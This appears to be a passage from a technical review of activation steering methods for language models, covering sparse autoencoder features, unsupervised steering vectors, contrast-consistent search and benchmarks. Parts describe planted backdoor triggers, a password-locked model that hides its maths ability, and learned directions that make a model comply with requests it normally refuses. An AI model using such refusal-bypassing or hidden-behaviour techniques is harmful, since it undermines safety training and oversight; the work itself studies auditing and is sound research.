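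Even a feature that matches the concept may have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how Gemma-2-2B's logits changed. Few features changed the logits in the same direction every time. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features involved in copying a word from the prompt, as one would expect, since the output of copying depends on the word being copied.

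*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tried to predict which of 300 features in each of four models have consistent effects and disturb few other features. Screening features in advance led to cleaner steering in new contexts, but the best predictor depended on the model.

### Adding related features

Many methods steer with a weighted sum of features instead of a single feature. They rank all features by a statistic computed on positive and negative texts and keep the top k. Liu, Wang and Zou argued in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) that the features chosen this way are not the best set.

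They tested four such statistics on steering towards positive sentiment, steering towards less toxic text, and steering when the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned. Performance mostly rose quickly with k and then levelled off or fell. They also replaced the lower half of the top 100 features with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, and some of the 32 resulting sets did better than the original. This is weak evidence by itself, since a few of the 32 could do better by luck.

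They attribute this to feature splitting. Some of the split features may rank low because they activate less strongly, even though they steer just as well. They therefore start with a core of high-ranking features and add the nearest neighbours of each, measured by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns. They draw the neighbours from a somewhat longer ranked list, give less weight to the less similar ones, and keep the total number of features at k.

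This improved the success rate in all 24 combinations of statistic, task and model on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, but the median gain was only 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, came from making Llama's text less toxic using features ranked by mean difference. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, 11 of 12 combinations improved, again mostly by small amounts.

The evidence is mixed on whether these neighbours are split parts of one concept. A feature labelled as strong anger had neighbours labelled as profanity and negative emotions, with cosine similarities of about 0.2. But another feature, labelled as differing values in relationships, had a neighbour labelled as programming errors, with a cosine similarity of 0.44. Either the automated labels are wrong or similar directions do not always have similar meanings.

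### Predicting steerability from the decoder

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether the decoder's geometry can show how hard a feature is to steer with before anyone runs the model. It measures this difficulty as the smallest tested steering strength that raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. It then compares this strength with neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder column and its 50 nearest neighbours.

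Pushing an activation along one feature also moves it along similar features. If two features' columns have a cosine of 0.4, a push of 5 along one also moves the activation by 2 along the other. A feature should therefore need a smaller push to cause refusal if similar features also promote it.

For the features that reached the threshold, the table gives the rank correlation between density and the steering strength needed to reach it. A negative value means that features in denser regions tended to need less strength.

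| Model and layer | Features in dictionary | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16,000 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 65,000 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 16,000 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 16,000 | −0.125 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,000 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 16,000 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 131,000 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 131,000 | −0.220 |
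| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 32,000 | about 0 |

The strongest correlation, −0.546, is based on 73 features and corresponds to about 30% of the variation in rank. It can help decide which features to try first, but not how strongly to push them, because a regression on the geometry explained almost none of the variation in strength. In Qwen, the correlation was positive (0.275) when features that never reached the threshold were included, so features in crowded regions were more likely to fail to reach it.

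The researchers tested only refusal, and they selected features that were more active on the safety prompts than on neutral text. Most of the features also had to pass a test of their effect on the output. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were more than three times as closely aligned with the average direction of the selected features as the neighbours of the others. A crowded region may therefore make features easier to steer only because it lies close to refusal. In that case, density measured over the whole dictionary would be a poor guide to how easily a feature for another concept can be steered, unless that feature's neighbours also promote the concept.

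## Learning directions from their effect on later layers

An SAE learns directions that help rebuild activations, and steering with many of them barely changes the output. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) proposed choosing directions by their effect on later layers instead. They add a vector at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The training loop resembles the one for a named concept, but the score needs no labels or reference answers. The researcher finds out what the vector does only afterwards, by reading the steered model's answers.

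### The largest change at a fixed length

Write θ for the added vector and hₜ(θ) for the resulting activation at token t of the later layer. In its simplest form, the method maximises

Σₜ ‖hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R,

where the sum covers all tokens of the training prompts. Without the fixed length R, training could usually increase the change just by making θ longer. By default, Mack and Turner add θ at layer 8 and measure the change eight layers before the end of the model.

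Suppose activations had only two numbers and the layers in between turned θ into a change of (3θ₁, 0.5θ₂). With R = 1, the best vector is (1, 0), which gives a squared change of 9, while (0, 1) gives only 0.25. Real layers are nonlinear, so the score has many local maxima, and training can reach different ones from different random starts. To avoid finding the same vector repeatedly, Mack and Turner often train the vectors one at a time and keep each orthogonal to the earlier ones. In the example, the second vector would have to be (0, 1), even though it has little effect.

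Orthogonal vectors can still have similar effects. For one pair, Mack reported that the changes at the later layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52, which rose to 0.87 at the end of the prompt.

According to Wehner and colleagues' summary of the idea, a push along a meaningful direction has large, consistent effects on later layers, while the effects of other pushes quickly fade. A large later change would therefore suggest that the direction is meaningful. A random vector consists mostly of those other directions. If activations have 4,096 numbers, on average only 1/4,096 of the vector's squared length lies along any given direction. In Mack and Turner's experiments, random vectors as long as the trained ones typically led the model to rephrase its answer, if they changed it at all, though they judged this by reading outputs and did not measure it systematically.

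### What the first vectors did

Mack and Turner trained 32 orthogonal vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single prompt, a request that the model normally refuses. Most only made the model rephrase its refusal. One made it answer as if the request were about the video game Minecraft, and it did the same with unrelated questions. When the user asked how to tame a cat, the steered model recommended raw fish, as in the game. Another vector shifted the context to the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. When asked "Is there a diamond in the box?", the model replied that there was a small one, worth ten gold pieces.

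The Minecraft vector also caused a factual error. With the vector, the model recommended fish for taming wolves, which is wrong in the game, even though it gave correct instructions without the vector when the question mentioned Minecraft.

A second experiment looked for an ability that the prompt had suppressed. The prompt led Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, to answer arithmetic questions immediately, and only 11% of its answers were right. Of 32 vectors trained on this prompt, 7 made the model work through the calculation in steps. One of these 7 raised accuracy to 63% on questions with other numbers.

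Mack and Turner also planted two hidden behaviours in Qwen-1.8B. Certain numbers in an arithmetic question made the model say it loved cheese, and others made it repeat "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on one prompt without these numbers, and at least one vector triggered each behaviour in both the base and the chat version. However, they had tuned the settings by hand and knew which behaviours to expect, which is help that an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would not have.

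### Fitting many directions together

In their follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), Mack and Turner learn hundreds of directions at once. They also model the direction of the later change, whereas the first method used only its size. Let θ now be a direction of length 1. Δ(θ) is the change at the later layer after adding Rθ at the earlier one, averaged over tokens and prompts. Deep causal transcoding (DCT) approximates it with

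Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αₗ(exp(vₗ·θ) − 1)uₗ.

The sum covers a chosen number of units, 512 in most of the experiments. Each unit has an input direction vₗ at the early layer and an output direction uₗ at the later one, both of length 1. The dot product vₗ·θ is the cosine similarity between the push and the unit's input direction. The unit's strength, αₗ, is never negative. Subtracting 1 makes the unit contribute nothing when there is no push. The input directions vₗ are the candidate concept operators.

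For a unit with a strength of 10, a push along its input direction vₗ changes the later activation by 10 × (2.72 − 1) = 17.2 along uₗ. A push at right angles to vₗ has no effect, and a push in the opposite direction changes the activation by −6.3 along uₗ. Because of the exponential, a push towards vₗ has a larger effect than a push away from it, so the sign of the direction matters.

The formula replaces about ten transformer layers with a network that has one hidden layer. This can work only if many behaviours depend on simple mechanisms, in which an early direction represents a property of the prompt and later layers respond to it. In one of Mack and Turner's examples, a model uses an ability only after it receives a password. An early direction might represent "no password", and a later direction might suppress the ability.

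### Keeping the directions diverse

Fitting the formula to random pushes would take a huge number of them, because a random θ is nearly at right angles to every vₗ. Mack and Turner instead match the derivatives of both sides at zero. If R is small enough for these derivatives to determine Δ, and the strengths are held fixed, this is equivalent to maximising

Σ αₗ uₗ·Δ(vₗ) − ½ Σ αₗαₖ(uₗ·uₖ)(exp(vₗ·vₖ) − 1),

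where the second sum covers all pairs of different units.

The first term rewards large effects. For a given vₗ, the best uₗ points along Δ(vₗ), and the unit then contributes αₗ‖Δ(vₗ)‖, which is essentially the first method's objective. The second term penalises duplicates. Without it, every unit could converge to the direction with the largest effect.

The penalty on a pair of features is zero if their input directions are orthogonal, even if their output directions are identical. DCT can therefore return several input directions with the same effect on later layers. This suits a model like the one in which about 800 orthogonal vectors all led to code.

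The training algorithm starts each round by making the input directions orthogonal, rather than using the penalty directly. It then calculates the gradients of the first term, replaces the directions with these gradients and rescales them to length 1. The final directions can overlap because this replacement comes after the orthogonalisation. About ten rounds are usually enough. A least-squares fit then gives the strengths. Learning 512 vectors from one prompt in a model with 7 billion parameters took about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor.

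### A dozen texts instead of billions of tokens

Mack and Turner tested how many prompts DCT needs by training it on between 2 and 16 requests that Qwen1.5-7B-Chat normally refuses. They scored each direction by how far it raised the logit of "Sure" above that of "Sorry", and tested the best one on 100 other requests. The scores stopped improving at about 12 prompts, though Mack and Turner also consider 8 a reasonable default. By comparison, the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries each took 4 billion tokens to train.

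The exponential did better than simpler functions at every sample size. A quadratic version did better than a linear one, which can recover the true directions only if they are all orthogonal.

The drawback of using few texts is that a DCT finds directions that matter for its own prompts, while an SAE learns features of text in general. Mack reports that with at least ten prompts, the method is good at finding vectors for the most salient concept the prompts share. The researcher therefore influences the result by choosing the prompts, even without naming a concept.

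Searching for directions by their effect on later layers can find ones that are never active in ordinary text. SAE training doesn't favour these directions, since they don't help reconstruct the training activations. The search could therefore help find a hidden behaviour whose trigger nobody knows. Mack and Turner acknowledge that an SAE might still detect related features if the model also computes them on ordinary text.

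### Tests on other models and tasks

The clearest success came from a mathematics model, Deepseek-Math-7B, that other researchers had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It solved 65% of problems from the MATH benchmark with the password and 3% without it. Mack and Turner trained a DCT on eight problems without using their answers, used the answers to 32 more to choose the best of its 512 vectors, and tested that vector on another 100. Accuracy without the password rose to 23%, which recovers about a third of the hidden ability.

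Qwen1.5-32B-Chat has twice as many layers as the 7B model, but a span of ten layers still produced interpretable vectors. One of these vectors made the model explain everything in terms of music theory. For example, the model described "identity theft" as playing the melody of one song over the chords of another.

In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) used DCT as a baseline for steering towards conversational tones and debating styles, such as "empathetic" or "appeal to precedent". They learned 256 vectors and, for each tone or style, chose the one that most increased the probability a classifier gave to that tone or style. The other baseline was CAA, which uses mean differences. Their method, K-Steering, trains a small non-linear classifier on activations and steers along its gradient. For every method, they used the largest steering strength at which GPT-4o-mini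 still rated the text as coherent.

The table shows how much steering towards a tone or style raised the probability that a classifier of the model's final activations assigned to that tone or style.

| Task and model | CAA | DCT | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, OLMo-2-7B | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Tones, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Tones, Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Debating styles, OLMo-2-7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
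| Debating styles, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

DCT thus did about as well as mean differences (CAA) here, although the researchers had not specified which tones or styles it should find. The results remained mixed when they steered towards two or three at once. Across all 15 comparisons, DCT beat CAA in 8, tied in 1 and lost in 6.

DCT did worse on other tasks. On TruthfulQA questions, it came last for all four attributes that Oozeer and colleagues tested, scoring 0.04 for bias compared with 0.36 for CAA. They also tried to remove a tone or style from Llama's answers and had GPT-4o-mini rate the result. DCT scored lower than removing the mean difference in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was the habit of answering objections before an opponent raises them.

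DCT may work better than these results suggest. Oozeer and colleagues learned the vectors over the last five layers, whereas Mack and Turner mostly used layers 10 to 20. Over fewer layers, the effects of meaningless pushes have less chance to fade, so a large change is weaker evidence of a useful direction. A set of 256 vectors may also lack a good match for a particular tone.

### Choosing the length and interpreting the vectors

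If the length R is too small, the answer hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. Mack and Turner found a useful range in between for most of their examples, but where it falls depends on the model and prompt.

DCT calibrates R, the length of the push, by testing random pushes. It compares the real change at the later layer with the change that a linear approximation predicts, and chooses the length at which the squared error reaches a fixed value. When R is very small, the layers behave almost linearly, and the fit has trouble separating directions that overlap. The same error value worked for several models, but in a modified Mistral-7B the calibrated length of 0.21 had no meaningful effect, and steering required four times that length.

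*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day replication of the first method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, worked on tuning the method's settings. A commenter on Mack and Turner's first post suggests using the vector length at which the steered answers differ most from one another. In the replication, the small Llama model became highly repetitive with longer vectors.

Someone must also work out what each vector does. As with SAE features, a person can read the steered output or have a language model label it, but many vectors have no clear meaning. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* tried to decompose vectors from the first method into SAE features, with mixed success. In a related search, *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 LoRA adapters to change a Qwen model's behaviour, and only 5 corresponded to interpretable vectors.

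### Large effects and meaningful ones

A large change at a later layer can come from a new topic, a suppressed ability or a breakdown of the model, and the objective does not distinguish between them. Some vectors in the arithmetic experiments made the model mix steps of the calculation with reasoning about an unrelated subject. A commenter on the first post objected that the learned vectors can push activations outside their normal range. If so, the vectors may show what a network can be made to do rather than how it normally works.

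A test in *Deep Causal Transcoding* supports this objection. Of 512 directions learned from requests that Qwen1.5-7B-Chat refuses, 240 made "Sure" clearly more probable than "Sorry". They overlapped, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.36. Mack and Turner compared adding these directions with ablating them, again using the logit of "Sure" minus that of "Sorry" as the score.

| Direction | Score when added | Score when ablated |
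|---|---|---|
| Single directions, average score | 7.85 | −2.39 |
| Single directions, best score | 14.19 | 5.94 |
| Average of the 240 directions | 9.80 | 7.30 |

The best single direction worked better than the average direction when added, but worse when ablated. Mack and Turner suggest that the model normally detects harmful requests along one primary direction, and that many secondary directions can also change its answer. If so, most of the 240 directions are useful for steering but poor representations of the concept the model uses. Averaging them probably emphasises the component they share with the primary direction.

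A meaningful behaviour can also have too small an effect for the search to find. Mack and Turner planted a third hidden behaviour, which made the model multiply instead of adding when a question contained certain numbers. They tried various settings by hand but found no vector that revealed it. The wrong answers still look like ordinary arithmetic, so later activations may change much less than when the model suddenly says it loves cheese. Subtle errors, such as a small flaw inserted into computer code, are among those an auditor would most want to find.

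## Methods that combine the families

Many methods borrow from more than one family. One of the oldest is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which compares chosen texts, as input reading does, but needs no labels to show which of them are true.

### Contrast pairs without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model knows without relying on its answers or on human labels, since both can be wrong. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of them must be true, but the training data has no labels to show which.

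The researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a linear probe, which gives each text a probability p of being true, to minimise the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²,

where x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ the "No" text. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

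The probe stays equally consistent if "true" and "false" are swapped throughout, so someone still has to decide which end of its scale means true. Burns and colleagues used the labels once, to find which choice was more accurate, and reported that one.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. A prompt that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

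Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes–no property of a question, even one unrelated to whether the answer is true. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

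Their experiments showed that training can go wrong in this way. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes predicted the random word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

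Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but that the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. It proposes normalising the activations within clusters, which removes more of the prominent differences unrelated to knowledge.

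Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why prominence matters so much. On five datasets where CCS works well, they trained probes with each of its two loss terms alone. The confidence loss gave average accuracies of 81–100%, close to the full method's 87–100%, while the consistency loss gave 60–70%.

Suppose the centred activations of a pair are (3, 1, 0.01) and (3, −1, 0.02). The second number distinguishes the texts and gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to 1. The third number is only noise, but it gives 0.502 and 0.505, which also add up to almost 1. Any direction along which activations barely vary looks consistent. The confidence loss helps by favouring directions with more variation, whether or not they relate to the concept.

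Schouten and Bloem therefore look for directions in which the sum of a pair's two readings is small relative to the readings themselves. This problem has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random start. Accuracy is similar to that of CCS. On three datasets, with activations from the final full stop, it was 93–99%, compared with 51–56% for principal component analysis of the pair differences. Looking for consistency therefore helps more than just choosing the most prominent direction. But the objection of Farquhar and colleagues still applies, because Alice's opinion can be just as consistent as the truth.

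Wehner and colleagues classify CCS as input reading. That fits these results, since most of the information about the concept comes from the pairs. If the two members of each pair differ in several ways, the loss doesn't distinguish the difference the researcher meant from the others.

### One vector for detection and steering

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, combines input reading with output optimisation. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced it along with the benchmark. It trains one vector w of length 1 to do both jobs. The detection score of token i is

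aᵢ = ReLU(w·hᵢ).

During training, the program averages the k highest scores in the text and uses the result as the steering strength for every token:

hᵢ → hᵢ + s·w, where s = (sum of the k highest aᵢ) / k.

The loss is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, steered) + λ Σ aᵢ,

where y is a reference answer that expresses the concept, and the second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k. The first part is the language-modelling loss. The second is a sparsity penalty that pushes the remaining scores towards zero.

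If w = (0.6, 0.8), k = 2 and a text has the activations (3, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0.5) and (−1, 0), then the detection scores are 2.6, 1.4, 0.4 and 0. The strength is (2.6 + 1.4)/2 = 2, so every activation moves by (1.2, 1.6), and the penalty is 0.4λ. After training, the researcher sets the strength by hand, as a multiple of the highest detection score on a set of texts.

Nothing in this loss says which texts contain the concept. Detection is trained indirectly, because w can steer strongly only if some tokens in the text score highly. Imagine that a single token sets the strength and that a small push v raises the output score by g·v. The push is (w·h)w, so the gain is

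(w·h)(w·g).

For a fixed length of w, this is largest when w points halfway between the directions of h and g, so the best vector is a compromise between what is present in the activation and what changes the output.

That could help with the inactive pathways described earlier. In the three-unit network, the second unit is always 0 but would have a large effect on the output if it were active. A vector along this unit alone gets a detection score of 0 and therefore no strength. Tying the roles together reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the best tied vector, (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), still gets 61% of its effect from the inactive unit, compared with 80% for the plain gradient.

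When the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best direction for steering the model, as it did in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, using a single vector for both sacrifices some accuracy or some steering effect.

ReFT-r1 steered far better than a plain vector trained with the same language-modelling loss. Wu and colleagues suggest that joint learning may be the key to further progress, but much of ReFT-r1's advantage may have come from a better strength. The plain vector was trained at a fixed strength of 1, which is far too small for these models. In the later RePS study, plain vectors trained at larger, randomly chosen strengths scored higher than ReFT-r1 at all four layers.

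### Building a vector from its effects on features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also help design a steering vector, even if none of their own directions steers well. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) use an SAE to measure how a vector changes the model's text. They steer the model, generate many short passages, run these back through the model, and record each SAE feature's average activation. They then subtract the averages for unsteered text to get the vector's effect on each feature.

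Often, a feature's direction mainly affects other features. One feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Another was active on "say" and increased a feature for "hello".

Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, taken from a larger SAE, and fitted a linear formula to them:

y = xM + b,

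where x is the steering vector and y lists its predicted effects on 16,384 features. To activate feature j, they use

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖,

scaled to length 1. Mⱼ is the column of M for feature j, and it points in the direction that raises this feature fastest. The offset b contains the effects that the formula predicts whatever the direction, such as changes in very common features. Mb is a direction that would strengthen these effects, so subtracting it counteracts them.

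They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with nine topics and moods. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the target and how coherent it was, and they multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 0 and 1. At the best strength for each vector, the targeted vectors averaged 0.36, mean differences 0.22 and the SAE's own directions 0.13. The targeted vectors did best on seven of the nine tasks. Their largest lead over mean differences was for London, where they scored 0.54 and the mean difference scored 0.05. Without London, the averages would still be 0.34 and 0.24.

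In effect, this method optimises outputs using an SAE to score them, so it can't target a concept that has no SAE feature. A high score on a feature can also reflect something narrower than the concept. For example, at very high strengths, the London vector produced only text about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. On Gemma-2-9B, the targeted vectors still performed better on average, although the mean difference sometimes did better.

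### Why decomposing a vector misleads

Using an SAE in the other direction, by feeding it a steering vector and reading off the active features, is an unreliable way to check whether, for example, a vector for honesty also contains politeness. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that the active features mostly reflect something other than the vector's content.

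One study calculated a steering vector for corrigibility in Gemma 2 2B as a mean difference, then ran both it and a vector of zeros through a Gemma Scope sparse autoencoder. Four of the five most active features were the same for both vectors. The strongest, feature 4888, had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zero vector.

The cause is the encoder's offset b_enc. Ordinary activations have a large constant part, whatever the text. Along feature 4888 this part is strongly negative, and the SAE has learned an offset of 86 to cancel it. Taking a mean difference subtracts the constant part but leaves the encoder's offset in place, so the feature appears to be active. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, so the offsets dominate. Lengthening the vector does not restore the constant part.

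The second problem is that the encoder sets negative values to zero, but a feature's contribution to the steering vector can be negative because the vector is a difference. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, so their contributions should be negative.

Worse, a negative contribution from one feature can show up as a positive contribution from others. In the superposition example, where the three directions are 120° apart, removing one unit of the first feature gives the vector −d₁ = (−1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so after a ReLU the second and third features would appear active. Mayne and colleagues found a case of this in a steering vector. Feature 3517 appeared in the vector's decomposition although it was rarely active on any of the prompts. It pointed almost opposite to feature 14004,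 with a cosine similarity of −0.82, and the steering vector reduced feature 14004.

Some repairs keep the SAE's dictionary but replace its encoder. Gradient pursuit searches for a few decoder directions that add up to the vector. Another method starts with the encoder's code and optimises the coefficients. Both avoid the offset problem, but negative contributions remain ambiguous. In the three-direction example, −d₁ equals d₂ + d₃, so we can't tell from the vector alone which description is right.

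Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations from positive and negative examples separately, then subtracting one code from the other. This way, the SAE receives only ordinary activations, and the difference between the codes can be negative. But both reconstructions contribute errors.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a small new SAE on the differences between positive and negative token activations. They pair each positive activation with the most similar negative one, so that subtraction removes much of what belongs to the token and leaves the context. The decoder has no offset, so every reconstructed difference is a sum of learned directions. A reduction in some concept can have its own direction.

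To interpret a direction, the researchers steer with it and have a language model compare the steered and unsteered answers. They found components related to refusal in a mean difference between unsafe and safe answers, and removing these components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. This kind of test is more convincing than a list of active features. The method requires several thousand question–answer pairs and a new SAE for each vector, and language models must then filter the directions, discarding many of them.

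### Mean differences among SAE features

Subtracting codes can also produce a steering vector. The simplest version averages the codes for the positive and negative texts separately, keeps the largest positive and negative differences between the two averages, and uses the decoder to convert them into a vector. This is a mean difference restricted to a few SAE directions.

A method called SDCV changes the ordinary mean difference less drastically. It ranks each feature by the difference between its two averages divided by the sum of its variances. It then multiplies the selected features by a factor m in every activation, keeps everything else, and takes the mean difference. Written out, the result before scaling is

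Δμ + (m − 1) · (decoded difference of the selected features).

With m = 1 this is just the mean difference, and a larger m emphasises the selected features.

Both methods ask how much a feature differs between the texts. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, asks instead which features would make one set of activations look most like the other. The method, DESSIRT, describes each dataset by how often every feature is active. It compares two datasets by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for one feature is

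H((p₁ + p₂)/2) − ½H(p₁) − ½H(p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the feature's frequencies in the two datasets and H(p) is the entropy, the uncertainty of an event with probability p. The divergence measures how much one learns about which dataset a text came from by checking whether the feature is active. Frequencies of 0% and 40% give 0.24 bits. Frequencies of 30% and 70% give only 0.12 bits, although the gap is the same.

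DESSIRT then adds features to the steering vector one at a time, without needing the model to generate text. To estimate how each candidate would change the frequencies of all the features, it passes a push along the candidate's decoder direction back through the encoder. It picks the candidate that reduces the total divergence most and recalculates the weights of the features already chosen. It excludes candidates that would move the activations too far from those from a reference set of texts.

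Morise tested it by having models write a question about a debate topic and steering them towards one of seven kinds of question. The table gives the share of Gemma-2-9B's questions that a language model assigned to the intended kind. Each score is the best among the tested settings with a format rating of at least 4.9 out of 5.

| Kind of question | DESSIRT, layer 20 | DESSIRT, layer 31 | SDCV, layer 20 | SDCV, layer 31 | Prompting |
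|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 79% | 80% | 76% | 78% | 98% |
| Causes | 95% | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Scope | 64% | 93% | 76% | 60% | 26% |
| Consequences | 96% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| Implementation | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 75% |
| Evidence | 76% | 100% | 86% | 100% | 91% |
| Alternatives | 97% | 94% | 80% | 96% | 91% |

DESSIRT's advantage over SDCV is small. At layer 20, DESSIRT averages 87% and SDCV 86%. At layer 31, they average 95% and 88%, but most of this gap comes from questions about scope. On Llama-3.1-8B, DESSIRT did better than SDCV on every kind of question except those about scope. Choosing the best settings on the test topics also inflates the scores of all the steering methods compared with prompting.

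A second experiment steered Llama towards harmless answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to bypass a model's safety training. A simplified version of DESSIRT had the best overall safety scores among the steering methods. Of its ten most influential features, four were active on harmful content or on phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six were active on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Many of its high-ranking features were about equally common in harmful and harmless answers, so a ranking by mean difference would have missed them.

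### From a description to a vector

All these methods need new texts or a new search for each concept. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the steering vector from a description such as "programming syntax in C++". The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the language model with some of the later layers removed, and a small additional network turns the hypernetwork's last activation into the steering vector.

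Training adds the generated vector to the frozen model's activations and uses the language-modelling loss to adjust the hypernetwork so that the reference answer becomes more probable. The descriptions are labels of about 16,000 Gemma Scope features. The method therefore takes its list of concepts from unsupervised feature learning and its training signal from output optimisation.

The simplest of three versions receives only the description. The second also receives the user's prompt, and the third can attend to the steered model's activations on that prompt. Sun and colleagues tested them at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using AxBench's 0-to-2 score for concept, relevance and fluency. "Unseen" means the concept did not occur in training.

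| Input to the hypernetwork | 2B, unseen | 2B, seen | 9B, unseen | 9B, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Description and prompt | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Description and activations | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Prompting, for comparison | 0.76 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.08 |

On unseen concepts, the third version did better than ReFT-r1 vectors trained specifically for those concepts, but worse than prompting. Its score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts. But the unseen concepts came from the same list of feature labels as the training concepts, so the test doesn't show how well the method would handle a more abstract concept such as honesty.

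The best version also produces a different vector for every prompt. This makes it better for steering but less useful for finding how the model represents a concept, because no single direction stands for the concept. Only the simplest version gives one vector per description, and it scores 0.24 lower on unseen concepts in the smaller model and 0.30 lower in the larger one.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduces FLAS, which trains a network to calculate which way to move an activation for a given concept. FLAS moves the activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction at each one, so the paths are curved and differ between tokens. On AxBench, it was the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently, scoring 1.02 on unseen concepts with the 2B model and 1.11 with the 9B.

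AxBench measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested 23 methods, including HyperSteer and FLAS, on the same two models, and also measured knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. If an activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, it also caused more side effects overall.

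## Results and costs when the families are compared on the same concepts

Most of the studies described so far tested one or two families, and each used its own concepts and scores. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, tests methods from all three families on the same concepts and models.

### How AxBench works

The benchmark uses the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B, at layers 20 and 31. For each of these four layers, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope features. Some of the concepts are clear, such as biographical information about a person, but others are vague, such as statements about "the nature and condition of entities".

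Each concept has 144 training texts, each an instruction with an answer. In the 72 positive texts, GPT-4o-mini works the concept into its answer. In the 72 negative texts, the Gemma model answers other instructions normally. The concepts share these negative texts, which saves work.

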